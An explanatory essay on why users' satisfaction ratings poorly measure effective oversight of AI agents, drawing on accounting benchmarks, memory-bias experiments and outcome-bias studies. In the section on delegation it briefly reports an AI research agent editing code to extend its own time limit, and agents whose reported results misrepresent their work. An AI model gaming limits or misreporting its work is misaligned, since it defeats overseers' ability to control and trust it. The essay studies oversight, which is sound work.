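# Why users' own reports are weak evidence of effective AI agent oversight

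## What effective oversight is and what a user's report can show

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools and changing files, accounts or other systems. The person who assigns the task is usually still responsible for supervising the agent. Afterwards, an employer or the agent's seller may ask that person to rate how things went, and may be too quick to treat a high score as a sign that the supervision was sound.

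Suppose the office manager of a small law firm asks an agent to reconcile an account for December, which means comparing two records of the same money and explaining any difference. The agent replies in a short message that the two balances agree, the supporting comparisons pass, and three entries totaling $2,950 need a new label. The manager glances at the message, sees nothing alarming and rates the experience 5 out of 5.

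The manager is invented, but the message is the real final answer of an agent running the model Muse-Spark-1.1. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of bookkeeping tasks in simulated companies, reprints it. The agent made 41 tool calls but missed the error that accountants had built the task around. The firm had booked $23,500 of contract attorneys' fees as an ordinary expense, when it should have recorded them as money advanced for a client. The agent retrieved the bills but never opened the addendum that explained how to treat them. It took the zero balance in the advances account as a sign that nothing needed correcting, although the balance would also be zero if the firm had recorded advances in the wrong account. The answer met 11 of 24 grading criteria.

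Misses of this sort are common on the benchmark. The best model that Benchek and colleagues tested met 59.4% of the criteria on reconciliation tasks. On a newer set of 100 accounting tasks, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* puts the top score at 71.5%, and even the best models fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try. (The benchmark's designers chose tasks that models found hard, so everyday error rates may be lower.)

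We can learn little about the supervision from the manager's 5, because the manager might well have given the same score if the agent had been right, or after spending an hour going through the bills. To say anything more exact, we need to describe what there was to supervise.

### What a user hands over, and where they can step in

Delegation is a user's decision to let an agent do a task and how much of the work to check. The manager's glance was therefore part of the delegation, even if the manager did not think of it as a choice.

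*The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 primer by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes an agent as a language model joined to an "action layer". The model interprets the user's goal and turns it into a plan, and the action layer carries out the plan with software tools. A driver who follows a navigation app delegates an action, but the user of an agent also delegates discretion, the judgment about which procedure to follow. The law firm's request didn't list any files, so the agent chose which documents to open, and chose wrongly. Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the room this leaves for an agent to diverge from what the user wanted. One of their examples is The AI Scientist, a research agent from the company Sakana AI. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments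 faster.

A user can act on this gap before, during or after the run. Before the run, the user can restrict the agent's access to folders and services, cap its budget, require approval for consequential steps and give it background information. Deciding how much to specify is difficult, because the agent has to guess at the method if the instructions are sparse, and writing exhaustive instructions takes up the labor that delegation was supposed to save.

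During the run, the user can watch the trace, which is the displayed record of the agent's steps and reasons, and can approve or refuse individual actions. If auto-approve is on, the agent acts without asking each time. Following the trace is hard because the agent works quickly and may change its plan while the user is still reading.

Afterwards, the user can review the result and the steps that led to it. This can also take a lot of work. In one study that Passi and Singh describe, a team of five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Most people will read the answer and skip the messages, but the answer can misrepresent the work that led to it. In *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) had six models turn invoices, bank statements and contracts into journal entries and then a balance sheet. DeepSeek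 Chat's entries added up to the correct balance sheet in 47.3% of cases, but the balance sheet it reported was correct in only 6.7%. Three other models had gaps of 26 to 31 percentage points.

Conversely, an answer can look right when the work behind it is bad. In the computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did their fieldwork, researchers asked an agent to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the group, but the agent used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the final numbers fell within tolerance. The team found the shortcut only when they went back over the agent's steps.

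### Four components of effective oversight

Effective oversight finds the errors that matter and gets them corrected in time. Passi and Singh say it needs knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention.

Knowledge is a realistic understanding of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail. The manager would have benefited from knowing that the strongest models in the accounting benchmark usually found the right documents but then made errors of accounting judgment. Observation means being able to see and interpret the agent's work, including its assumptions and intermediate steps. In the law firm's case, the important detail was that the agent had not opened a document, which a summary of completed steps is unlikely to show. Control is the power to direct the agent, for instance by limiting its data access or forbidding certain actions. Timely intervention means pausing, redirecting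 or undoing the work before errors compound, which for the law firm would mean before it closes its books for the month.

Intervention depends on the other three, because a stop button is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. Yet in the systems Passi and Singh observed, builders put most of their effort into intervention and sometimes control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) likewise warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable.

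The framework is based on earlier research and on fieldwork among specialists who test agents for a living. It lists four conditions but gives no scale for measuring them, and a user could meet all four and still miss an error through inattention. It does show that the manager's rating, which answers a question about the experience, covers none of the four.

### Perceived, behavioral and effective oversight

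*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes perceived, behavioral and effective oversight in its analysis of an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully users say they checked the agent's work. Behavioral oversight is the checking that an observer could record, such as reading, testing, questioning, interrupting and rejecting. Effective oversight is what users achieve, and the researchers used a blunt measure of it, which was whether the participant found and fixed an error they had planted.

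In one of their tasks, the agent had to write code that totals a customer's charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Suppose one user reruns the example supplied with the task, asks the agent to check its work and tries a canceled charge. This user has done a lot of behavioral oversight and may sincerely report having been careful, but all of these checks could miss the fault. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose it, because the total should be zero. A second user might silently read the code for three minutes, notice the missing subtraction and change one line. This oversight would be effective, though an activity log would show almost none of it.

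Perceived oversight can also be low when the actual oversight was good. An accountant who catches the $23,500 error may wonder what else is wrong in the file and report less confidence than the manager who caught nothing. A user can also feel in charge without checking or catching anything. One of the 12 regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed pointed out that even a long exchange can be mindless if the user only says "yes", "no" or asks the AI to fix whatever failed. Some interviewees knew at the time that they were letting things through, while others realized it only later. One of the latter said that discovering their AI tool had cited an article that did not exist "snapped me out of it".

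When an agent makes no mistakes, the user has no errors to catch, so the run looks the same whether the user was vigilant or absent. Calling the oversight of such a run effective means claiming that the user would have caught an error had there been one, and the run does not directly test that claim.

### Kinds of report

"User feedback" covers several kinds of report. A satisfaction rating is a score for how good an interaction, result or product was. Confidence is the user's belief that the finished work is correct. Self-rated thoroughness is the user's judgment of how carefully they checked. Later recollection is what a user says about any of these after days or months, for example that handing over the December accounts was a good decision and that they had checked the results properly.

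Only users' ratings of their confidence and thoroughness, collected soon after the task, come close to measuring perceived oversight. Dissanayake and colleagues collected the two separately because a person can be sure of a result without having examined it. Satisfaction is a less direct measure. Mitchell and colleagues observe that users pursue their own goals while also overseeing the agent, and a satisfaction score mostly reflects how well those goals were met. The manager's score, for example, would mostly reflect that the December accounts seemed finished. Recollections have the additional problem that memory may have altered the user's original judgment.

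### What "weak evidence" means

Statisticians have an exact way to express how much a piece of evidence is worth. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is under two rival hypotheses. For a favorable report on an agent, it is

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{favorable report} \mid \text{good oversight})}{P(\text{favorable report} \mid \text{poor oversight})}$$

The odds that oversight was good, given the report, are the odds before hearing it multiplied by the ratio. If the ratio is 1, the odds don't change, so the report provides no evidence about whether oversight was good, even if the user is sincere.

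Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of users who supervised well give a high rating, and so do 70% of those who supervised badly. A high rating is then 80/70, or about 1.14, times as likely after good oversight as after bad. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the oversight was good should move to about 53% on seeing the high rating. With a ratio of 10, the same person should move to 91%. The rating in the first case is weak evidence, despite the 80%, because 70% of the users who supervised badly also gave a high rating, and someone who collects only ratings can't see that figure.

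The threshold for "weak" evidence varies by field. *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* gives a rough guide for medical tests, in which a ratio between 1 and 2 means a minimal increase in the likelihood of disease and only a ratio above 10 means a large one. Forensic scientists are stricter. On a verbal scale described in NASW's *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, a ratio of 4.5 is still "weak or limited" evidence. A rating with a ratio of 1.14 would be weak by either standard.

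In principle, many weak reports could add up to strong evidence. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* shows that the number of repeated tests needed to reach a given level of certainty is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. At a ratio of 1.14, going from 50% to 95% would take 23 favorable reports in a row, compared with two at a ratio of 10. But this calculation assumes that the reports are independent of each other, given the quality of oversight. If the manager gives a 5 every month because the summaries always look tidy, the later scores add very little to the first.

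The ratio also depends on the question asked and the answer given. For example, a user who had not looked at the agent's work would be unlikely to report, "I noticed that it was ignoring refunds, and fixed it."

Measuring the ratio requires more than a survey. *Screening for Alcohol Problems* explains the same calculation for the AUDIT, a questionnaire about drinking. The calculation compares how often at-risk drinkers and other people get a given result, so it requires another way to tell the two groups apart. For agents, it requires knowing, without relying on the user's word, which errors the work contained and which of them the user caught.

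A person who rates an agent draws on memories of the decision to delegate, how the work has turned out so far, and any errors they noticed. Each of these can be favorable even when oversight was poor. People tend to remember an option as better because they chose it (choice-supportive bias). When they judge a decision, they tend to give its result more weight than it deserves as evidence (outcome bias), so careless supervision looks wise after a lucky run. And a silent error, one that gives no outward sign, cannot lower the rating of someone who never found it. If all this is right, a favorable report is weak evidence that anyone was overseeing the agent well.

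The step most open to challenge is the one from saying that poor overseers can give glowing reports to saying that such reports are little evidence of good oversight. That poor overseers sometimes give them shows only that the ratio's denominator is above zero. For the ratio to be near 1, poor overseers must give glowing reports almost as often as good overseers do. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a satisfaction score and a question about thoroughness. The ratio could even fall below 1, because careful users find more of the agent's mistakes and may like it less for that reason.

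## Choice-supportive bias in remembering a decision to delegate

Someone surveyed a week after handing work to an agent answers largely from memory, and choice-supportive bias can make the option they chose seem better in hindsight. Suppose the law firm's manager considered reconciling the December account by hand but gave it to the agent instead. By late January, the manager may remember the agent as more thorough than it seemed at the time, or the manual method as slower.

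Choice-supportive bias is easy to confuse with confirmation bias and sunk-cost reasoning. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and believe evidence that fits what one already thinks, and it doesn't require a choice. For example, a manager who has merely heard that agents are good at bookkeeping may check only the entries that are likely to be right. Sunk-cost reasoning means continuing with something because of the time or money already spent on it. A manager who keeps an unreliable agent because it took three weeks to set up may still remember all its faults.

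The psychologist Leon Festinger used the term "cognitive dissonance" for the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, such as "I gave this agent the accounts" and "this agent is careless". People can reduce the discomfort by thinking better of the agent, so dissonance may be one cause of choice-supportive bias. But people may also misremember their options without feeling any discomfort.

Such misremembering can happen through selective memory, in which a person remembers the facts that favor the choice and forgets the others. The manager remembers the agent's tidy summary but forgets that it never mentioned the addendum to the bills. Misremembering can also happen through a source-monitoring error, in which the person remembers a real feature but credits it to the wrong option. The manager may correctly remember that someone compared the bills with the bank statement line by line, but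 think the agent did this when it was a bookkeeper in November.

### The asymmetry score

People fill gaps in memory by inference, so their source-monitoring errors can favor the option they chose. Someone who remembers that one of two job candidates was intelligent, but not which one, may reason that it was probably the one they picked. *Misremembrance of Options Past* (Mather, Shafir and Johnson, 2000) tested whether people do this.

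Students chose between two imaginary job candidates, blind dates or roommates, each with a list of good and bad features. One potential roommate, for example, was good at resolving conflicts but often got drunk enough at parties to pass out. After 5 or 45 minutes of other tasks, the students saw these features mixed with new ones and had to say whether each had belonged to the first option, the second or neither.

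The researchers then computed how far each student's answers favored option A over option B:

$$S = (P_A + N_B) - (N_A + P_B)$$

Here $P_A$ is the proportion of positive features that the student credited to A, $N_B$ is the proportion of negative features credited to B, and so on. They then converted each score to standard deviations from its scenario's average and reversed the sign for students who had chosen B. A positive "asymmetry score" therefore means that a student's memory favored the chosen option more than other students' memories did.

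Suppose a student credits A with 60% of the positive features and 30% of the negative ones, and B with 20% and 50%. Then $S$ is (0.6 + 0.5) − (0.3 + 0.2), or 0.6. If the average in that scenario is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the student is 0.8 standard deviations above average. The asymmetry score is 0.8 if the student chose A and −0.8 if the student chose B. Subtracting the average prevents a false result when one option is more appealing, because students who rejected that option remember it favorably too.

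The table gives the average scores. For the last row, the researchers asked students which roommate they would reject and counted the other as chosen. An asterisk marks a score that differs from zero by more than chance would easily explain.

| Scenario | Students | Delay | All features | Positive | Negative | New features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job candidates | 142 | 5 min | .22* | .26* | .07 | .17* |
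| Blind dates | 75 | 45 min | .22* | .38* | −.19 | −.05 |
| Roommates, first sample | 77 | 45 min | .35* | .45* | .12 | .21 |
| Roommates, second sample | 172 | 5 min | .44* | .48* | .20* | .38* |
| Roommates, rejecting one | 207 | 5 min | .28* | .30* | .13* | .21* |

Students remembered the chosen option more favorably every time, by between 0.2 and just under 0.5 standard deviations. The effect was stronger for positive features than for negative ones, perhaps because students remembered the negative ones better and had less need to guess. In the job scenario, they matched 95% of the negative features they recognized to the right candidate, compared with 82% of the positive ones.

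The evidence for selective memory was weaker. In the blind-date scenario and the second roommate sample, students recognized more of the chosen option's good features than of the rejected option's. Mather and colleagues found no such difference for bad features in any scenario.

### Believing that one chose

People sometimes forget what they chose, so researchers can test whether the bias follows the actual choice or the remembered one. Henkel and Mather (2007), in *Memory attributions for choices*, had 80 students make five choices and tested them two days later. Fifty of them misremembered at least one choice, and for those choices they credited more good features to the option they thought they had chosen than to the one they had actually chosen.

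In a second experiment, the researchers waited a week and then falsely told some participants that they had chosen an option they had rejected. Participants remembered more favorably whichever option they were told they had chosen. The features that supported the supposed choice also felt more vivid to them, so a user may vividly remember an agent's good points and still be wrong.

Petter Johansson and Lars Hall's choice-blindness experiments use a similar deception over a much shorter time. A participant picks the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter uses a card trick to hand over the other photograph. Many participants don't notice and explain why they preferred a face they had turned down. A user who gives fluent reasons for having trusted an agent may likewise be making them up on the spot without realizing it.

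Who made the choice also matters. *Choice-Supportive Misremembering* (Lind, Visentini and colleagues, 2017) reviews experiments in which people who were randomly assigned an option did not favor it in memory. But in *The role of free choice in memory for past decisions* (Benney and Henkel, 2006), participants who were told that the assignment was in their best interest, based on their personality profile, showed about as much bias as people who had chosen freely. An employee whose IT department says it picked an agent to suit the employee's work might therefore remember the agent as favorably as someone who picked it personally.

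Lind and colleagues divide choice-supportive memory errors into four types:

- Misattribution: crediting a real feature to the wrong option.
- Fact distortion: remembering, say, a 1 km walk to work as 500 m because one chose that house.
- False memory: remembering a feature that neither option had.
- Selective forgetting: losing the facts that count against the choice.

They consider the evidence solid only for misattribution, and only when researchers test memory by showing people a list of features. Only one study they reviewed looked for the bias in free recall, and the bias did not appear. None of the studies tested memory more than two days after the choice. (Their rules excluded Henkel and Mather's one-week experiment because it gave people false information after the choice.) These gaps limit what we can infer about surveys. A checklist of an agent's features resembles the tests that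 produced the bias, while an open question such as "How did it go?" is closer to free recall.

### Did the choice change anything?

All of this assumes that choosing an option makes people see it more favorably, but they may have chosen it because they already saw it that way. *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) raised this objection to a method that psychologists had used since 1956. Participants rate some objects, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. Typically, the chosen object's rating rises and the rejected object's falls. Researchers took this "spread" as proof that choosing changes preferences.

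Chen and Risen showed that a spread between the ratings of chosen and rejected options would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. They assume that ratings reflect preferences on average but contain some random error, and that people usually choose what they prefer. Suppose a woman gives two albums 7 out of 10 although she likes one slightly more. She will probably choose that one, so her choice gives information about her preference that her first ratings were too imprecise to show. When she rates both albums again, with fresh random error, the chosen one will probably come out ahead, even though her preference is the same.

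One of their examples is an earlier experiment with four-year-olds. The researchers found three stickers that a child rated equally, let the child choose one (A) over another (B), and then offered B against the third (C). Children took B 37% of the time, close to the one-third expected if their preferences never changed and all six possible rankings of the stickers were equally likely. Only three of those rankings put A above B (ABC, ACB and CAB), and C is ahead of B in two of them. The 37% figure seems to show that rejecting B made children like it less, but it can be explained without any change in preference.

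Chen and Risen then had 80 people rank 15 art prints twice. Everyone also chose between the two prints they had ranked seventh and ninth the first time. Half made this choice between the two rankings, and half made it after both. In the group that chose between rankings, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places. In the group that chose afterwards, the prints they would later choose and reject had already moved apart by an average of 1.75 places. The difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance.

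Some replies concern the mathematics. According to *When Flexibility Is Stable*, a study of preferences for smells, the psychologists Sagarin and Skowronski argued that the objection treats choices as a perfectly reliable guide to preference, and that it matters less the more random choices are. They were right that randomness weakens the objection, but Chen and Risen assume only that choices reflect preferences better than chance. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that Chen and Risen's theorem is incorrect as stated, although part of it can be rescued. Neither reply explains why some prints moved apart before anyone chose between them.

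Experiments in which choices cannot reveal existing preferences are a better answer. Sharot and colleagues (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, told participants that they were choosing between two holiday destinations shown too briefly to see. The screen showed only nonsense letters, so participants had no basis for a preference. They still came to like the destination they thought they had picked, but not one that a computer picked for them. The choice-blindness experiments also break the link with earlier preferences, by swapping photographs.

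Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, pooled four results from studies that dealt with the objection and estimated an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier analysis of uncorrected studies. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, analyzed 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and estimated the effect at 0.40.

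*Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2023) reports one large negative result. People chose between a target lottery and another that was plainly better or plainly worse, so the researchers could decide at random who would take the target and who would turn it down, without deceiving anyone. Later, both groups chose the target over a third lottery at almost the same rate. But the first choice involved no trade-off, and the lotteries had stated odds and prizes. People judging whether an agent did careful work have much less information, so the corrected rating studies are probably the better guide. They indicate that choosing does change preferences, though by less than psychologists once thought.

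Chen and Risen were writing about ratings, but a version of their objection applies to the memory experiments too. Most of the students who chose roommate A already liked A's description more. They may have paid closer attention to A's good points as they read, which would explain both their choice and their better memory of those points. The extra correct attributions to the chosen roommate are therefore weak evidence that choosing had any effect on memory.

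The new features are harder to explain this way, because nobody could have paid attention to a feature that wasn't there. Scores for these features were positive and statistically significant in three of the five data sets, so at least part of the distortion seems to arise when people try to remember. Earlier liking could still play a role, because a student who had always preferred A might guess for that reason alone that an unfamiliar good feature was A's.

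The later experiments are stronger evidence than the study from 2000 that the bias is real and not just a trace of earlier preferences. Participants whom Henkel and Mather misled with false reminders remembered more favorably the option they believed they had chosen, even though they had originally preferred the other one. Benney and Henkel's "best interest" group had not made a choice at all.

### A week after choosing auto-approve

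Suppose a user tries a coding agent in two modes, first approving each command and then with auto-approve on. The user settles on auto-approve, and a week later a survey asks which safeguards the agent offered.

The user may remember seeing a command on the screen before it ran and credit auto-approve, although this happened in the other mode. If the survey lists "warned me before deleting files", the user may tick it even if neither mode gave such a warning. Both answers would be sincere, and both would make the supervision look better than it was. A log can show which mode was on, as Claude Code's logs do, but it can't correct the user's memory. If the agent overwrote a spreadsheet and the user noticed, the user will probably remember that accurately, since the bias is weak for bad features.

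Applying this research to memories of delegating to an agent is an extrapolation. The students in the 2000 experiments read about imaginary people and never lived with their choices, while the user has done real work with the agent for a week. Mather and colleagues suggest that richer memories of real decisions may counteract the bias, but that the wish to have chosen well may strengthen it.

They also expect source-monitoring errors to be most common when people have few specific memories to go on. If so, the bias should be strongest in the users who watched least. Unlike someone who reviewed every step, a user who turned on auto-approve and left has little to remember except the final message and the decision to trust the agent.

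This affects the likelihood ratio, the measure of how strongly a favorable report points to good oversight. Suppose survey scores follow a bell curve, good overseers score half a standard deviation higher on average than poor ones, and half of the good overseers give a favorable report. Then about 31% of the poor overseers do so too, and the ratio is 1.62. Now let the bias raise scores by 0.4 standard deviations, borrowing the effect that Enisman and colleagues found for preferences:

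| Whose scores the bias raises | Favorable reports, good overseers | Favorable reports, poor overseers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 50% | 31% | 1.62 |
| Everyone's | 66% | 46% | 1.42 |
| Only poor overseers' | 50% | 46% | 1.09 |

In these illustrative figures, a bias shared by everyone would weaken the evidence a little, while one confined to inattentive users could remove most of its value. Complaints also seem to deserve more weight than praise. When the bias raises everyone's scores, an unfavorable report becomes a slightly better sign of poor oversight, because the user gave it despite the bias.

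### Ratings from people who wanted an AI

Even without a delay, people's ratings of an AI can depend on whether they chose it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with a final sample of 944 people. Participants recalled an emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with a chatbot or a human stranger. The researchers then assigned them a partner at random, told them which kind it was and had them exchange messages for five minutes.

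Participants who chose the AI and got it rated empathy, enjoyment and satisfaction higher than people who talked to a human. Those who wanted a human but got the AI mostly did not. They did report more satisfaction than people with human partners, but this showed up only when the researchers combined the two experiments. The AI doesn't seem to have behaved differently toward the two groups. When the researchers had a language model score the empathy in the AI's messages, they found no difference between the groups.

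One part of this result applies to agents. People can rate similar work differently depending on whether they wanted an AI to do it. Most reviews of a commercial agent presumably come from people who chose to use it, so high scores partly reflect who writes the reviews.

But the result from Shi and colleagues is not evidence of choice-supportive memory. Participants gave their ratings straight after the conversation, and the study randomized the partner but not the choice. People who chose the AI already expected it to be less judgmental and to give better advice, so Chen and Risen's objection applies here as well. The participants also had no work to supervise or check for errors, and a person receiving comfort is a reasonable judge of whether it helped.

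### Language models as raters

A company that has a language model rate the agent's work, to avoid relying on users' faulty memories, may still get biased ratings. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that models can have much the same bias as people. It tested 17 models on a version of Henkel and Mather's memory test. Most were more likely to credit a good feature to the option they had chosen, even though the correct answer was still in the text they were given. A few, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed no significant bias on this test.

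The researchers also had 19 models choose between two candidates and then interpret neutral traits of both. Another model scored how favorable each interpretation was, from −5 to 5. In one comparison, the chosen candidate's traits averaged 2.30 and the rejected candidate's −1.6 when the prompt said that the candidate "was chosen". When the prompt said "was chosen by you", the averages were 3.50 and −2.3. The 284 people who did a similar task averaged 2.11 and −2.17, so a model is not necessarily a worse rater than a person.

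The bias was generally smaller in larger models, and training can reduce it. In *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2,500 examples designed to teach them to judge a feature independently of which option was chosen. Before training, GPT-4o was 12 percentage points more accurate on the memory test at matching good features to the chosen option than to the rejected one. After training, the difference was 1 point.

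These models are one or two generations old, and newer ones may do better. Still, a model that helped choose an agent's approach is poorly suited to grade the result. A company that uses such a model as a rater should at least remove from the prompt any mention of who made the choice.

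## Outcome bias and what a clean record shows

Outcome bias means giving a decision's result more weight than it deserves when judging how good the decision was. The law firm's manager glanced at one short message before accepting the December reconciliation. That glance will look like a sensible use of time if nobody ever discovers the misfiled $23,500, but negligent if an auditor finds the error in March, even though the manager knew the same things in December either way.

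Hindsight bias also comes from knowing the outcome, but it makes people overestimate how probable that outcome was beforehand. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who knew how a story ended gave that ending a higher probability than people who didn't, even when he asked those who knew to answer as if they didn't. A manager with hindsight bias thinks in March that the agent was always likely to get the account wrong, while a manager with outcome bias may accept that the risk was only 2% and still think worse of the decision because the error happened.

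### Two ratings for one decision

To isolate outcome bias, researchers have to keep the probabilities fixed. Baron and Hershey (1988) did this in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* by stating the probabilities. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. Twenty students rated the quality of thinking behind this decision and others like it, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Each student saw the case twice, once with a successful operation and once with a fatal one, with other cases in between.

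Readers of medical stories may suspect that the physician knew something they weren't told. To avoid this, another experiment had 40 people rate choices between sums of money on a scale from −30 to 30. The researchers told them that a fair roulette wheel settled every gamble and that the person choosing had no information the raters lacked. The table gives average ratings from both experiments.

| Decision | Scale | After a good outcome | After a bad outcome |
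|---|---|---|---|
| Physician chooses heart surgery | −3 to 3 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Patient chooses heart surgery | −3 to 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Physician chooses liver surgery | −3 to 3 | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Patient chooses liver surgery | −3 to 3 | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| 80% chance of $300 over a sure $200 | −30 to 30 | 7.5 | −6.5 |
| 50% chance of $200 over a sure $100 | −30 to 30 | 3.0 | −8.9 |

The first experiment probably understates the effect. Students gave both versions of a case the same rating 46% of the time, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

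Ratings also depended on outcomes that never happened. A man who took the sure $200 got an average rating of 15.1 if the gamble he declined would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. A user who checks everything and finds nothing wrong may similarly decide that checking was a mistake.

Baron and Hershey's last experiment comes closest to delegation. They asked 111 students to imagine another student choosing gambles for the two of them. One deck had 26 red and 26 black cards, a "mystery deck" had an unknown mix, and a red card would win each of them $20. Participants said how willing they were to let the other student choose, then answered again after learning how that student's first two choices had turned out. When the other student tried the mystery deck, then the ordinary one, and won both times, 13 participants became more willing to hand over the next decisions and 1 became less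 willing. When the other student lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

The winner was the worse decision maker. Drawing a red card from a deck of unknown composition suggests that most of its cards are red, so the winner should have stayed with that deck. The loser had drawn a black card and was right to switch. The results made participants more likely to delegate to the winner, who had reasoned badly.

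These samples were small, but the main finding has held up in a much larger one. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-surgery case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient had made the decision, the average ratings were 1.76 and 0.90, a difference of 0.77 standard deviations.

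The evidence on what people believe about their own judgments is less clear. In 1988, Baron and Hershey asked eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but as a group those seven still showed the bias. In the replication, only 44 people said outcomes should not count. Their ratings still differed by 0.64 standard deviations, although with so few people the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08. Most of the others thought outcomes should count, so they may have been following a rule they would defend.

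### When an outcome is legitimate evidence

There is a case for judging by outcomes. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, criticized research like their own. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, reports their argument that the studies fail to establish that judging by outcomes is a bias.

The reasoning behind this already appears in the 1988 paper. Someone who judges a decision often doesn't know everything the decision maker knew, and the outcome is irrelevant only to a judge who does. Suppose a nurse leaves a bed railing down and the patient falls out. The fall is some evidence that the patient was restless that night and that the nurse could have seen it. Without other information, it is reasonable to suspect that a disaster came from bad decisions.

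Some participants in these experiments may have assumed that a physician knew more than the story mentioned. This would be consistent with the effect being larger for physicians than for patients in both 1988 and 2023. But hidden knowledge can't explain the ratings of gambles, because nobody has inside information about a fair roulette wheel.

Lipshitz replied that the criticism relies on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent", the fallacy of arguing that because bad decisions cause bad outcomes, a bad outcome must have come from a bad decision. That argument is deductively invalid, but a bad outcome can still be a good reason to suspect a bad decision if bad decisions lead to bad outcomes more often than good decisions do. The strength of that reason depends on the likelihood ratio, so Lipshitz's reply is better as a warning against treating outcomes as proof than as an answer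 to the objection.

For AI agents, whether the objection holds depends on what the person judging the supervision already knows about it. An employer who knows only that an employee's agent has caused no trouble can legitimately treat that record as evidence about how the employee supervised it. But an employee who accepted 20 reconciliations after reading only the final messages already knows how little they checked, and 20 good results don't make that checking more thorough.

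The employee can still learn about the agent from its results. Each run that turns out to be correct is a reason to expect the next one to be correct, just as each red card is evidence about the mystery deck. The employee may even be justified in checking less in future. But it is outcome bias to also treat the good results as proof that it was wise to skip the checks at the start, when there was not yet any evidence that the agent was reliable.

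After six months, though, the employee may no longer remember how closely they read the first few reconciliations, and may infer from the good results that they were careful. They are then judging their past self from the outside, much as the employer does, and can learn no more from the record than the employer can.

### What 20 clean runs show

That amount can be calculated. Suppose that an agent makes a serious mistake in 2% of runs if nobody checks its work, that a careless user catches none of these mistakes and that a careful user catches 90% of them. Suppose also that the runs are independent and that every mistake the user misses eventually comes to light. A clean record is one in which no such mistake has got through. The chances of having one after 20 runs are:

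$$P(\text{clean} \mid \text{careless}) = (1 - 0.02)^{20} \approx 0.67$$

$$P(\text{clean} \mid \text{careful}) = (1 - 0.1 \times 0.02)^{20} \approx 0.96$$

Two-thirds of the careless users have a clean record, compared with 96% of the careful ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.96/0.67, or about 1.4, so an employer who thought there was a 50% chance that an employee was careful should raise that estimate to 59% after seeing a clean record.

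If users base their satisfaction ratings only on whether anything has gone wrong, the ratings add no information about oversight beyond what is in the record. The likelihood ratio for a high rating is then also at most 1.4, and it is lower if some users give high ratings after a failure.

A bad record is much stronger evidence than a clean one. About 33% of careless users have at least one serious mistake get through in 20 runs, compared with 4% of careful users. An employer who initially thought there was a 50% chance that an employee was careful should lower that to 11% after seeing a bad record. Baron and Hershey note that governments don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. On these figures, investigating failures first is a reasonable way to find poor oversight, but it would miss most careless users.

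The result depends heavily on the agent's reliability. The next table shows how the result changes with it, using the same 20 runs and the careful user's 90% detection rate.

| Runs with a serious mistake if nobody checks | Careless users with a clean record | Careful users with a clean record | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 82% | 6.7 |
| 5% | 36% | 90% | 2.5 |
| 2% | 67% | 96% | 1.4 |
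| 0.5% | 90% | 99% | 1.1 |

When an agent makes mistakes often, a clean record is fairly good evidence that someone was catching them. As agents improve, careless users get clean records too, so a clean record becomes weaker evidence of careful supervision. This matters most where failures are rare but serious, because an organization can go a long time without learning whether anyone would have caught one.

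Additional clean runs strengthen the evidence slowly. At a 2% failure rate, it takes 127 clean runs to reach a likelihood ratio of 10, at which point about 8% of careless users and 78% of careful ones would still have a clean record. The law firm does its reconciliation monthly, so it would need more than ten years to complete that many runs.

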